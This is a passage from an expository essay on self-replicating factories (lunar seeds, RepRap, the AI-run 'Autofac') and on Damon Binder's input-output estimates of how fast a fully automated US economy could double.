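| American use of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tonnes |
| American industry in more detail | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tonnes |

All three recipes reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest from Earth. A designer who wants full closure should build the machine from elements that are common on the site, for example by using aluminium wire instead of copper.

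### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

A factory that has the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. According to the appendix, proving closure in parts would require a list of every part in the seed and tens of thousands of hours of work. The team instead argued that it was plausible. Most machines consist of the same kinds of parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs and tubes, and industry makes these with about 300 techniques. The team thought that four would be enough for a factory to copy itself: plaster casting, extrusion, coating surfaces with metal vapour, and laser cutting.

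Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro argued that all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite set of machines can make them. This is true, but that set could be the whole of human industry, and their argument gives no reason to expect it to fit into 100 tonnes.

Precision is one obstacle. According to the appendix, small plaster castings would be accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, but the screws and guides of a good machine tool must be accurate to a few thousandths. The laser would have to remove the excess material.

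Electronics pose a different problem because the equipment is much heavier than its product. The team estimated that a plant to make the seed's electronics would weigh 7 tonnes, all of which the factory would have to reproduce with each copy. If the factory imported its chips instead, it would have 7% less to build and could copy itself about 7% faster.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. They calculate that such a machine could still produce its own weight in chips in 24 days, so it would be fast enough. The difficulty is that a chip maker needs lenses, pumps and pure chemicals that the rest of the factory does not use, and making each of these requires more machines. The problem has grown since 1980, and one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines now weighs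 more than the entire lunar seed.

### Later designs that live off the soil

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed colonies of solar-powered machines on Earth that would take their materials from ordinary soil and air and multiply until they could do work on the scale of a continent, such as supplying energy. The machines would specialize, so the colony would reproduce even though no single machine could copy itself. The engineer George Friedman thought a chapter in Freeman Dyson's book *Disturbing the Universe* had inspired Lackner and Wendt, according to Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)*.

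Earth has an advantage over the Moon, because its crust has more copper and its air supplies carbon and nitrogen. But a machine that makes its parts from dirt has to compete on Earth with an industrial economy where steel and motors are cheap, while on the Moon the alternative is to bring them from Earth by rocket.

Newer plans for the Moon start with less closure. In one model, industry there could begin with as little as an estimated 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years. People would operate the first machines remotely, and the machines would make only some of their own parts. Each generation would make a larger share of the next one, until the industry needed nothing from Earth.

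Space engineers now treat repair as a goal in itself. *Self Assembly and Repair for In Situ Resource Utilization* (2026) argues that self-healing materials and more adaptable robots make larger and more durable operations in space possible. Repair lowers the wear term in the growth formula. If an industry grows by 10% a year after losing 5% to wear, halving the wear raises its growth to 12.5% and cuts its doubling time from 6.9 years to 5.5, even if it builds machines no faster than before.

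### RepRap

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, began RepRap in 2004 to develop a printer that would make its own parts accurately but leave the assembly to people, who are much better at handling small objects. In return, it would make useful things for them. He had noticed that almost no living thing reproduces without help from other species. Flowers, for example, depend on bees and provide them with nectar.

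The printer melts a plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers. Jones and colleagues chose this method because it takes little force, so the machine does not need the heavy cast frame of a milling machine. The first version, Darwin, weighs 14 kilograms, and its materials cost about €500. It consists of steel rods held together by printed plastic parts. Builders buy the rods, screws, drive belts, motors, electronics, heated nozzle and plastic thread. A separate computer controls the printer.

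The printed parts have a volume of about 1,200 millilitres and take 63 to 80 hours to print at the machine's normal speed, after which someone has to assemble everything. *HydraRaptor's second child* (2009), a hobbyist's log of printing one set of 109 parts on another printer, records 22 hours for the eight corner brackets alone.

Darwin's first copy printed a part of its own on 29 May 2008 and worked as well as its parent. Accuracy did not fall from one generation to the next, because the builder can adjust each new machine. But the builder does this with callipers that RepRap cannot make, so the machine also depends on outside measuring instruments.

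Edward Sells, who designed much of the printer, counted its parts for his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009). He found that the printer made 48% of the parts that were not fasteners. Fasteners make up 73% of all the parts, so including them reduces the printed share to 13%. If the set of 109 printed parts is typical, the whole machine has about 840 parts, of which about 610 are nuts, bolts and washers.

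The share can also rise without any improvement in the printer. Some users replaced the ball bearings in the second version, called Mendel, with plain bearings, which raised the share from 48% to 57%. Sells thought a redesign could raise it to 67%, and new tool heads for resin, flexible plastic and a metal alloy that conducts electricity could raise it to 94%. He expected motors, cables, heating elements and some electronic components to remain unprintable for much longer. RepRap's website gives a figure of 70% and says that future versions will print circuits but not chips.

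A printer that made all its own parts would still have to assemble them to copy itself. Foresight Institute calls RepRap about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it makes about half of its parts and making parts is only half of the problem.

Its numbers nevertheless grew quickly. Jones and colleagues knew of four machines at the start of 2008 and estimated that there were about 4,500 two and a half years later, so the number doubled about every three months. That doubling time is about thirty times as long as it takes to print a set of parts. It is not really a copying time, because the total includes similar printers that companies made in other ways. The number of people who wanted a printer and had time to build one probably limited the growth.

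### Bradley's machine shop

In 1980 William Bradley, a consultant at NASA, investigated whether an ordinary machine shop could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle reprint much of his report. Bradley had visited a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that made farm and paper-mill machinery and had its own foundry, toolmaking shop and design office. He thought the company, with its workers, could have duplicated itself.

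Bradley's test was to take every machine in the shop apart and list the pieces. If the shop can make all of them, as well as the jigs and other aids the work requires, it can copy itself, provided someone operates it properly. He concluded that a shop with lathes, drills, milling machines and presses passes the test. It doesn't have to make anything else, so its designers can standardize parts and limit sizes. He thought a single general-purpose machine might do the work of the whole shop.

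He then replaced the machinists with mobile robots, which he called "factons". The shop could make most of a facton, but not its chips and memory. It would also need to buy steel rods and plates, abrasives, a power source, electric motors or drive belts, and heating equipment for hardening tools. Bradley suggested that factons could check their programs against one another's to find errors. He did not estimate how long a copy would take.

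### The Autofac

Feynman's design is close to Bradley's shop at one-fifth scale, with AI in place of the factons' programs. At that scale, an ordinary shop of 125 cubic metres and 6,250 kilograms would occupy one cubic metre and weigh 50 kilograms. The miniature shop contains robot arms, small machine tools, and special machines for drawing wire, winding motors, rolling sheet metal, making screws and grinding ball bearings. An AI model in a distant data centre uses camera images to control the work, while conventional software plans the tasks and calculates each tool's path. The model refers problems it can't resolve to a person.

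To make a copy, someone loads the box with 60 kilograms of supplies. It builds a second shed next to its own, then fills it with machines. Based on the materials the US economy uses, Feynman estimated that the supplies are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. The last 2%, a little over a kilogram per copy, includes copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels, tungsten welding tips and all the electronics.

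He estimated the copying time in four steps:

1. A machinist would need about a year to build a copy of a full-size machine shop. Feynman got this figure by subtracting the cost of steel from the price of the machines and treating the rest as wages. A professional machinist he asked agreed.
2. At one-fifth of the size, tools moving at the same speed have only a fifth as far to go, so the work takes a fifth of the time.
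3. The Autofac runs day and night, about four times as many hours as a person works.
4. It is clumsier than a person, so Feynman doubled the time.

The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or 5.2 weeks. At that pace, one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year and a billion in three.

Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out, so wear hardly affects the population's doubling time. If each machine makes exactly seven, the doubling time rises by less than 1%, because most of the machines at any moment are young. If each made only two, the doubling time would be about 7.5 weeks.

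The robots' clumsiness matters far more, and the figure of twice as long as a machinist is a guess. If they took six times as long, a copy would take 15.6 weeks, and three years would produce about a thousand Autofacs instead of a billion.

Feynman would begin by selling custom metal parts, which small firms already make to order. Later, the machines would build large windmills and a large steel mill on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where there is iron ore and constant wind. Neither could be small. A steel mill loses too much heat if it melts less than about a cubic metre at a time, and Feynman calculated that a mill of that size could supply 15,000 Autofacs. The design would therefore reach high closure only as a large colony, like Lackner and Wendt's, and each new machine would still need a kilogram of outside supplies.

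### The replies to Feynman

Many of the engineers who replied to Feynman thought that he had underestimated the work.

**Tool wear.** Cutting tools wear out quickly, and one critic called them a major cost. Feynman would replace the usual tungsten carbide with tool steel, which the Autofac can soften, recut and harden again. The critic answered that tool steel contains uncommon metals too, and that shops had good reasons to prefer carbide. Carbide also cuts several times as fast. Feynman based his machinist-year estimate on the prices of machines that modern factories make with carbide, so it should include some extra time for cutting with steel.

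**Alloys.** Feynman thought he needed a magnet alloy for motors, cast iron for frames and one hardenable steel for nearly everything else, though he was unsure about the steel. Another engineer pointed out that motor cores are usually made of thin, insulated sheets of a special steel. Magnetizing permanent magnets takes a powerful coil, but some motors don't use them.

**Wire dies.** Machines draw wire by pulling it through a small hole in a hard die. One critic said that a lathe and a milling machine can't make such a die, and that the Autofac would need other processes, such as cutting with electric sparks. Wire makers used holes punched in steel plates for centuries, so the Autofac could probably make poorer dies, but each missing process adds another machine to the box.

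If each Autofac were slightly less accurate than the machine that made it, later copies would soon fail. Feynman replied that engineers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that the Autofac would use their methods in every generation. His answer is strong because the machine-tool industry has relied on these methods ever since.

The Autofac can't make its processors, camera sensors or circuit boards. Feynman accepts this and buys them. One commenter suggested using simple chips and cheap cameras and working more slowly, but someone would still have to make the chips.

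**Reliability.** An engineer whose former employer had spent over a decade automating its production said that its machining cells often ran for six hours or more without help but still needed people for many jobs. At another site, two robots broke down because their cables flexed too much. The engineer who reported this estimated that designing a reliable system would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers. Others doubted that AI could follow a long list of tasks. That objection has weakened as AI agents have improved, but most of their long tasks are in software, which doesn't involve physical problems such as tangled metal shavings in a lathe.

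One critic objected to the whole idea, arguing that the industrial economy already reproduces itself and that specialists have chosen its materials and methods because they are cheap. Replacing plastic with steel, or carbide with tool steel, would therefore make every product more expensive. Feynman replied that he was aiming for a short copying time rather than low cost, provided that the output is worth more than the inputs.

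The growth formula partly supports him. A machine that wastes steel but copies itself quickly can outgrow one that uses less steel but copies itself slowly, as long as steel is cheap. But the critic's point applies fully to machine time. If making everything from one kind of steel takes 50% more machining, copying takes 50% longer.

### One machine, several closures

The most important objection concerned the 2%. A critic wrote that weight was the wrong measure, because steel's low price reflects how easy it is to work. He suggested measuring effort by the price of each input or the number of people who produce it. Feynman agreed that the 2% was far more valuable per kilogram than the rest.

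The choice of measure matters a lot for RepRap. The next table gives four measures for Darwin. The last two are estimates based on the volume of the printed parts and the price of plastic, about $20 a kilogram.

| Measure | Share that the printer makes |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, without fasteners | 48% |
| Number of parts, with fasteners | 13% |
| Weight | 8–11% |
| Cost of materials | about 4% |

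Counting parts gives a washer and a processor equal importance. The count helps find gaps, because a single missing part can stop a machine from working, but a designer can improve the result by replacing bolts with glue. Weight is the right measure for a lunar factory, because the cost of a rocket launch depends on the weight it carries.

RepRap's closure is higher by part count than by weight, but measuring by weight especially favors the Autofac. Its closure by weight is 98% if steel and lubricant count as raw materials, but zero if they count as purchases, because every kilogram comes from outside.

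Closure by value changes as Autofacs become common. Suppose the kilogram of electronics and other supplies costs $1,000, and the steel and lubricant cost $73. The machine draws 3 kilowatts, so five weeks of electricity costs about $260 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The machining replaces a fifth of a machinist's year, worth perhaps $12,000.

| Cost of one copy | First Autofac | When Autofacs are common |
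|---|---|---|
| Electronics and other supplies | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Steel, lubricant and electricity | $333 | $333 |
| Machining by the Autofac | $12,000 | $500 |
| Closure by value | 90% | 27% |

The machine and its inputs are the same in both columns. In the second, there are so many Autofacs that their work has become cheap, and bought-in parts make up most of the cost. Halving the machining cost again would then make a new Autofac only 14% cheaper, while halving the price of the electronics and other supplies would make it 27% cheaper.

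## How fast a fully automated US economy could double

Feynman estimated the Autofac's copying time by guessing how long a machinist would take to build one. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, started instead from government statistics on what American industry already does. In his four-part 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumed that robots and AI do all the work, that factories keep the production methods of 2017 and that the country does not trade. Such an economy could double about every 1.2 years if it reinvested all its output. But the United States makes so few machines today that its energy output would take four to five years to double for the first time.

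### An economy with two goods

Binder's result is a von Neumann growth rate. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) showed that an economy with given production methods has a maximum rate at which all its outputs can grow together. Von Neumann started from the observation that goods come "in the first place from each other". Workers enter his model only through the food and other necessities they consume, much as a furnace enters through its fuel.

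Two goods are enough to show how the calculation works. Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel:

- To make one machine a year, a machine works needs one machine in place and 0.2 units of steel a year.
- To make one unit of steel a year, a steelworks needs two machines in place.

This example assumes that ore and labour are free and that nothing wears out. Machine works that make 100 machines a year hold 100 machines and use 20 units of steel a year. The steelworks that supply them hold another 40 machines. The economy therefore has 140 machines and adds 100 a year, so it grows at 100/140 = 0.71 a year and doubles in 0.97 years. If making steel required no machines, the economy would grow at 1.0 a year and double in 0.69 years.

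Steel slows growth because the steelworks use machines that could otherwise make more machines. If each unit of steel took four machines instead of two, growth would fall to 1/1.8, or 0.56 a year. Wear also slows growth. If each unit of steel took two machines and 10% of all machines wore out each year, 14 of every 100 new machines would replace old ones, and growth would be 0.61 a year.

### From two goods to 398

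For an economy with many industries, the same bookkeeping takes the form

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out equipment and buildings, and gBx is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at the rate g. Nothing is left for households or export. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some list of outputs satisfies the equation in every industry.

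With M machines and S units of steel a year, the machine line of the equation is M = g × (M + 2S) and the steel line is S = 0.2M. Substituting the second into the first gives M = 1.4gM, so g is again 1/1.4.

Binder took the ingredients from the official US input-output tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, and used the 398 industries he could match to a product. He took the capital figures from companion tables, which list about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings. He added $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power stations that private industry relies on. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value each year, and buildings lose 2 to 4%.

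The capital figures are less detailed than the recipes. Statisticians publish capital stocks for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so Binder gave each detailed industry its group's average. A lathe builder is therefore assigned the same capital per dollar of output as a maker of air conditioners. This matters because the growth rate depends more on capital than on anything else.

### The results

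If labour is free and factories keep their present working hours, the economy grows at a rate of 0.61 a year and doubles in 1.1 years. The example economy in the first section took 2.4 years to double, even with all its output reinvested. It had three units of capital for each unit of yearly output, whereas Binder's economy concentrates on industries that produce much more per unit of capital and builds almost no houses or shops.

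Binder then let factories run longer hours, which yields more output from the same machines, and added costs one at a time.

| Costs included (each row adds one) | Present working hours | Round the clock, as in wartime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
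| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The headline figure of 0.59, a doubling in 1.2 years, comes from the middle column with every cost except consumption. It is close to the first result of 0.61 because the longer hours happen to nearly cancel the added costs. Without the longer hours, the costs lower growth to 0.45 and the economy takes 1.5 years to double. The last column allows no time for repairs or for machines to cool, so no real economy could grow that fast. Binder expected a robot economy to fall between the last two columns.

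Binder priced a robot body at $30,000. It can work day and night, so it replaces about four people, and it pays for itself in about six weeks. A computer server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the mental work of 130 people. If robots cost ten times as much and the work needed ten times as much computing, growth at wartime hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

The computing estimate is the shakier of the two. It comes from a 2020 study by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and his plausible range extends to about 100 times the midpoint Binder used. At the top of that range, a server would replace only 1.3 people, and computers would cost about $330,000 for each worker replaced. That is more than the roughly $220,000 of equipment, buildings and public infrastructure behind the average American worker today.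 In a reply to a reader, Binder accepted that very high computing costs could slow growth a great deal, but he expected them to fall quickly.

**Mining and energy.** Doubling the capital that mines and wells need lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70, and metals contribute little to this. Copper's supply is the most constrained of the bulk metals, since mined ore has declined from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring. Oil is a real limit, because building four times today's capital would use up most of the remaining oil.

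An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly than the headline figure. Before adding delays, Binder found growth rates of 0.45 a year with a grid of solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with a nuclear grid. If delays slow these by the same proportion as in the table, the doubling time is 1.6 to 1.8 years. The solar figure is too high, because four hours of storage cannot power a grid through the night. A reader made this point in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and Binder agreed.

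**Consumption.** The last row uses a standard economic model of how people weigh consumption now against consumption later, and gives a doubling time of 2.2 years at wartime hours. In his later essay, Binder estimated a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, but he thought competition would push reinvestment higher. If two countries start out equal and would each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, the one that does so produces about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

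Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using international tables with only 45 industries. He excluded Ireland and Britain because their data were unreliable. Results for the other 16 ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States was also at 0.54 in these tables, compared with 0.61 in the table with 398 industries, so the number of industries used can change the result by about a tenth.

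Other researchers have reached similar figures. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated in 2025 that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, and the economist Robin Hanson made a comparable estimate in 2001. This agreement is only limited support, because all of them assumed full automation and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. The research group Epoch AI checked one part of the question more independently. It studied robot component supply chains and how fast factories had expanded production of earlier kinds of robot, and found doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

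### Why delays matter more when growth is fast

If a factory takes a year to build, an economy growing 3% a year will be only 3% larger when the factory opens, so the delay matters little. But an economy that doubles every year will be twice as large by then, so the factory will add only half as much, relative to the rest of the economy, as it would have if it had opened immediately.

With a single kind of capital, the growth rate g solves

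g = a × exp(−g × T),

where a is the growth rate without any delay and T is the delay in years. Faster growth makes the last factor smaller, and that in turn holds growth back. These are the results for a delay of six months:

| Growth rate without delay | Doubling time | Growth rate with delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 14 years | 0.049 a year | 14 years |
| 1 a year | 8.3 months | 0.70 a year | 11.8 months |
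| 4 a year | 2.1 months | 1.7 a year | 4.9 months |

The delay barely affects growth in a slow economy, but it cuts the growth rate of the fastest one by more than half. Better machines that doubled the growth rate without delay from 4 to 8 a year would raise the actual rate only from 1.7 to 2.4, so shortening the delay becomes more valuable than improving the machines.

For the headline figure, Binder assumed an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive throughout a project, so on average they wait about half the construction time, and a six-month wait corresponds to about a year of building. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most large factories take one to two years. If the average wait for buildings were two years, growth at wartime hours would be below 0.5 a year even before accounting for the extra mining costs.

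### An economy that mostly makes machines

An economy grows at the von Neumann rate only if its industries are in the right proportions. In the two-good economy, that means five machines in the machine works for every two in the steelworks. For the real economy, Binder's equation gives the output shares needed for the fastest growth, and they are very different from today's.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at fastest growth |
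|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4% |
| Data centres for AI workers | almost none | 0.5% |

The first six industries make about a tenth of American output today and would make more than three-fifths of it at the fastest growth. Machinery's share would grow the most, to 16 times its present level. The shares are in today's prices, which would change a great deal, so they show the direction of the shift better than its exact size. The share of robots is low because, once each robot does the work of several people, making robots takes far less of the economy than making the buildings, metal and machines they work with.

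How long the shift takes depends on how much machine-building capacity the economy starts with. Suppose the two-good economy starts with 20 of its 140 machines in the machine works and 120 in the steelworks, and none of them can be moved. It makes only 20 machines a year and has far more steel capacity than it can use. The best plan sends every new machine to the machine works until they hold 300, the most that the 120 machines in the steelworks can supply with steel. This takes 2.7 years. After that, both industries grow at 0.71 a year.

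An economy that began with the right proportions would have reached the same 420 machines in 1.5 years. The bad start therefore causes a one-time delay of 1.2 years and doesn't change the later growth rate. The best path in the Fel'dman–Mahalanobis model starts the same way.

Economists call the general version of this result the turnpike theorem. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published it in 1958, naming it after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long journey, a driver does best to get onto the motorway quickly, stay on it most of the way and leave near the destination, even if the route is longer. Similarly, a planner with a distant goal does best to bring the economy to its fastest-growing proportions, hold it there, and switch near the end to producing the goods people want. The choice of those goods hardly affects the middle of the plan, so Binder could calculate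 the transition without specifying them.

### The first doubling of energy

Binder modelled the transition from the present American economy with a simpler table of 71 industries. He held household consumption and net exports at today's level and let a planner direct everything else toward growth. Machinery and metals doubled within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities were the slowest of the essential industries, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a great deal of capital. Binder measured the size of the economy by utility output, since everything takes energy to make.

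| Energy output compared with today | Present working hours | Round the clock, as in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures include the cost of robots but no construction delays. With half-year delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling at wartime hours takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3 years. With one-year delays and 30% reinvested, the first takes 6.7 years. Later doublings are faster because the economy has already moved most of the way to the proportions that let it grow fastest.

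The existing stock of buildings does not help much. Binder let the planner break up buildings and machines and reuse their parts, and this saved a few months at most. Much of the stock is housing, which is poorly suited to use as factories, and people are still using most of the rest.

The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler calculation, Binder imagined investors putting 13% of national income a year into a separate robot industry, about what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment. The industry matched the rest of the economy in about five years. With 0.1% of national income, it took about twelve. Each halving of the investment adds only about one doubling time of the robot industry, and going from 13% to 0.1% takes about seven halvings.

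Binder expected the early years to look more like a wartime boom than an age of plenty. Investors would bid against one another for machine tools and builders, prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories for a while.

Binder's transition model assumes that a planner knows what every industry needs and that each new plant runs at full rate as soon as it opens. It therefore leaves out delays like the one at India's Heavy Engineering Corporation, where a late foundry held back the plants that depended on it. Full automation would prevent strikes, but plants would still have to wait for castings. The estimate of four to five years is therefore closer to the time a well-coordinated economy would need than to a forecast for one in which thousands of firms each build part of the production loop without knowing whether others will build the rest.

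### Methods suited to cheap labour

All these figures are based on the production methods of 2017, which managers chose when workers were expensive and growth was slow. Binder also estimated how fast the economy could grow using existing or older methods better suited to robots. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from removing what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments, car parks and driver's cabs. If construction delays are as short as the fastest builders have achieved, this alone raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Binder was most confident about this step.

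Another gain comes from building less durable equipment. A machine that works for 30 years is worth its price when interest rates are 5%, because about 70% of its value to the buyer comes after the fifth year. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, less than 1% of its value would come that late. Building a cheaper machine that lasts five years, then replacing it out of the economy's much larger future output, makes more sense. How much cheaper the machines could be is uncertain. Binder's more optimistic case relies on limits that Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated for each kind of equipment, without measurements to support them.

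Growth would rise further if every plant ran almost as well as the best ones and used more labour in place of machinery. With all four changes, growth reaches about 1.3 a year. The effects of these last two depend on parameters that economists have estimated from much smaller changes than full automation.

Binder also considered older production methods that use less capital. Assuming free labour, the growth rate he calculated from American tables has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each ton of steel. A mill with fifty workers and little machinery was uneconomic at American wages but becomes worthwhile when robots are cheap. For each of 97 goods comparable across the years, Binder had a computer program choose the best method from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987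 and 2017. Together with the first three changes above, this brought growth to 1.7 to 1.8 a year.

The historical result depends on how accurately goods can be compared between 1947 and 2017. A kilowatt-hour is the same in both years, but machines changed, and for many of them Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted sales. The better-supported figure is the 1.1 a year he found when he used only goods measured in physical units and removed offices and other human needs.

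### Which industry takes longest to repay itself

The growth rate for the whole economy does not show which industry limits growth, so Binder calculated a payback time for each one. This is how long an industry's new capacity must run to produce as much of the industry's own product as was used, directly or through suppliers, to build it. An economy cannot grow faster than 1 divided by its longest payback time.

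In the two-good economy, adding capacity to make one machine a year takes one machine, so the machine works have a payback time of one year and a growth limit of 1.0 a year. Adding capacity to make one unit of steel a year takes two machines, which contain 0.4 units of steel, so the steelworks have a payback time of 0.4 years and a growth limit of 2.5 a year. The economy grows at 0.71 a year, below both limits, because each payback time counts only the industry's own product.

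| Industry | Payback time, today's methods | Payback time, all-electric economy on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

These figures assume wartime working hours and leave out delays, as well as offices and other things that only people need. On the same assumptions, the whole economy would double in about 7 months with today's methods and 17 months with solar power.

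Machine tools can reproduce themselves in about a month, so they would not limit growth for long once an economy had enough of them. They limit the growth rate to 12.6 a year, more than ten times the rate for the whole economy. They are still essential to the production loop, but an economy that has some can multiply them much faster than solar power. The 29-day figure is less certain than the ranking, since Binder estimated the capital of machine-tool builders from the average for all machinery.

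Solar power takes much longer than any other industry in the table to make back what went into building it, because today's panels and their supports are heavy, take a lot of electricity to make, and are built to last 25 years. Binder therefore designed a solar power system on paper for an economy that would replace it after a year. It uses a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground, with cheap iron batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. The system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Allowing for the factories that make it and for delays, energy output could double in about 16 days at best.

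Nobody has built such a system, and it depends on perovskite cells, a type of solar cell that manufacturers have not yet mass-produced. It also sets a limit for energy alone. Binder found that if energy were free, growth with today's methods would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel, machinery and buildings would limit it.

### Does every task have to be automated?

Every result so far depends on robots and AI doing all the work of making things. Doctors, lawyers and babysitters could all remain human, because making machines does not require their work. But it does require mining, construction, machining and repair, and a few tasks that robots and AI cannot do could stop machines from building more machines.

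Binder replied that those few tasks would limit growth only later. If people must still do one task in twenty, the workers whom robots replace elsewhere can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of people. At a doubling every 1.2 years, that takes about five years, and Binder expected AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. The argument is weaker for tasks that few people know how to do and most can't learn quickly, such as repairing lithography machines.

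Economists tend to give these last tasks much more weight. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, studied automation's contribution to past American growth and concluded that "weak links", tasks that stay slow while others speed up, would restrain future growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes their figures of 4% higher output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become visible some time after 2100.

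The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Jones and Tonetti estimate growth while automation spreads gradually and some tasks remain human, whereas Binder calculates what growth is possible once automation is complete. Their estimates therefore don't show that an economy without these weak links would grow slowly, although his calculation can't establish that the weak links will disappear. The disagreement is about how long the last tasks will take to automate, which can't be determined from input-output tables. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, similarly thought that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

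Chip factories are a practical test because robots already do much of their work. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who spent more than three years installing AI in them, puts the growth of advanced chip production at 14% a year. Its guess is that AI as capable as people would raise this to only 17 or 18%. That would shorten the doubling time from about five years to a little over four.

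The guess is about expanding today's factories with today's suppliers, while Binder asked how fast an economy could grow if it had already built everything in the right proportions. Chips are a small part of the capital in his calculation, and he argued that building a larger chip industry would make up for long waits. He admitted that he might have missed a bottleneck within a broader industry.

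### Fixed recipes and dollar values

Binder's equation also assumes that an industry sixteen times as large would need sixteen times as much of every input. Economies of scale and new technology would make the real economy grow faster than the equation predicts, while poorer ores and scarce sites would slow it down.

The method has worked over short periods. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder notes that the projection came within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy of 1950 still made most of the same things as in 1945, and no one has tested the method on an economy that shifted mostly to making machines.

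The tables are in dollars, while growth in Binder's sense is physical. For a single well-defined product this makes no difference. Suppose a machine costs $100 and a unit of steel costs $50. Making $100 of machines a year requires $100 of installed machines and $10 of steel a year, and making that steel requires another $40 of installed machines. The economy has $140 of capital and adds $100 a year, so it grows at 0.71 per year, as before. Any other pair of prices gives the same answer, because each price appears both in what the economy makes and in what it uses.

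Prices stop cancelling when one line of the table covers many products. A dollar spent on "electronics" may buy a cheap sensor or part of an advanced processor, and the equation treats the two as the same good, made in the same way. If a robot factory buys mostly processors, the equation would understate the capital needed to make them, because a chip plant needs far more capital than an average electronics plant. It can also overstate the capital needed if the machines that a growing economy needs are simpler than the average. Using Binder's 398 industries instead of 45 reduces the problem, but the capital figures for those industries still come from about 70 groups.

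## An automated industry that still buys some of its inputs

An automated industry can grow faster by buying an input than by making it, as long as outsiders sell the input cheaply and can keep up with the orders. But an industry that doubles every year or two soon outgrows its suppliers. After that, it can grow only as fast as the outside supply of any essential input that it can neither make nor replace. For humanoid robots, the first input to run short would probably be precision gears, after about five doublings of 2025 output. Engineers know how to make more gears, but it is less clear how fast anyone could expand the supply of advanced chips.

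### The price at which buying stops paying

The two-good economy in the previous section makes its own steel and grows at 0.71 a year. Suppose it closes its steelworks and buys steel by exporting machines, at a price of p machines per unit. A machine works with 100 machines makes 100 more each year and needs 20 units of steel, so it exports 20p machines and keeps the rest. Therefore

growth rate = 1 − 0.2p.

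| Price of a unit of steel | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 machines | 0.90 | 0.77 years |
| 1 machine | 0.80 | 0.87 years |
| 1.43 machines | 0.71 | 0.97 years |
| 2 machines | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| 5 machines | 0 | never |

Buying steel is better than making it as long as a unit's price is below about 1.43 machines. Making one unit of steel a year ties up two machines that could otherwise multiply at 0.71 a year in the machine works, so each home-made unit gives up 2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.43 machines of growth. In general, the break-even price of an input is the capital needed to make one unit a year, multiplied by the industry's growth rate, plus the cost of any materials.

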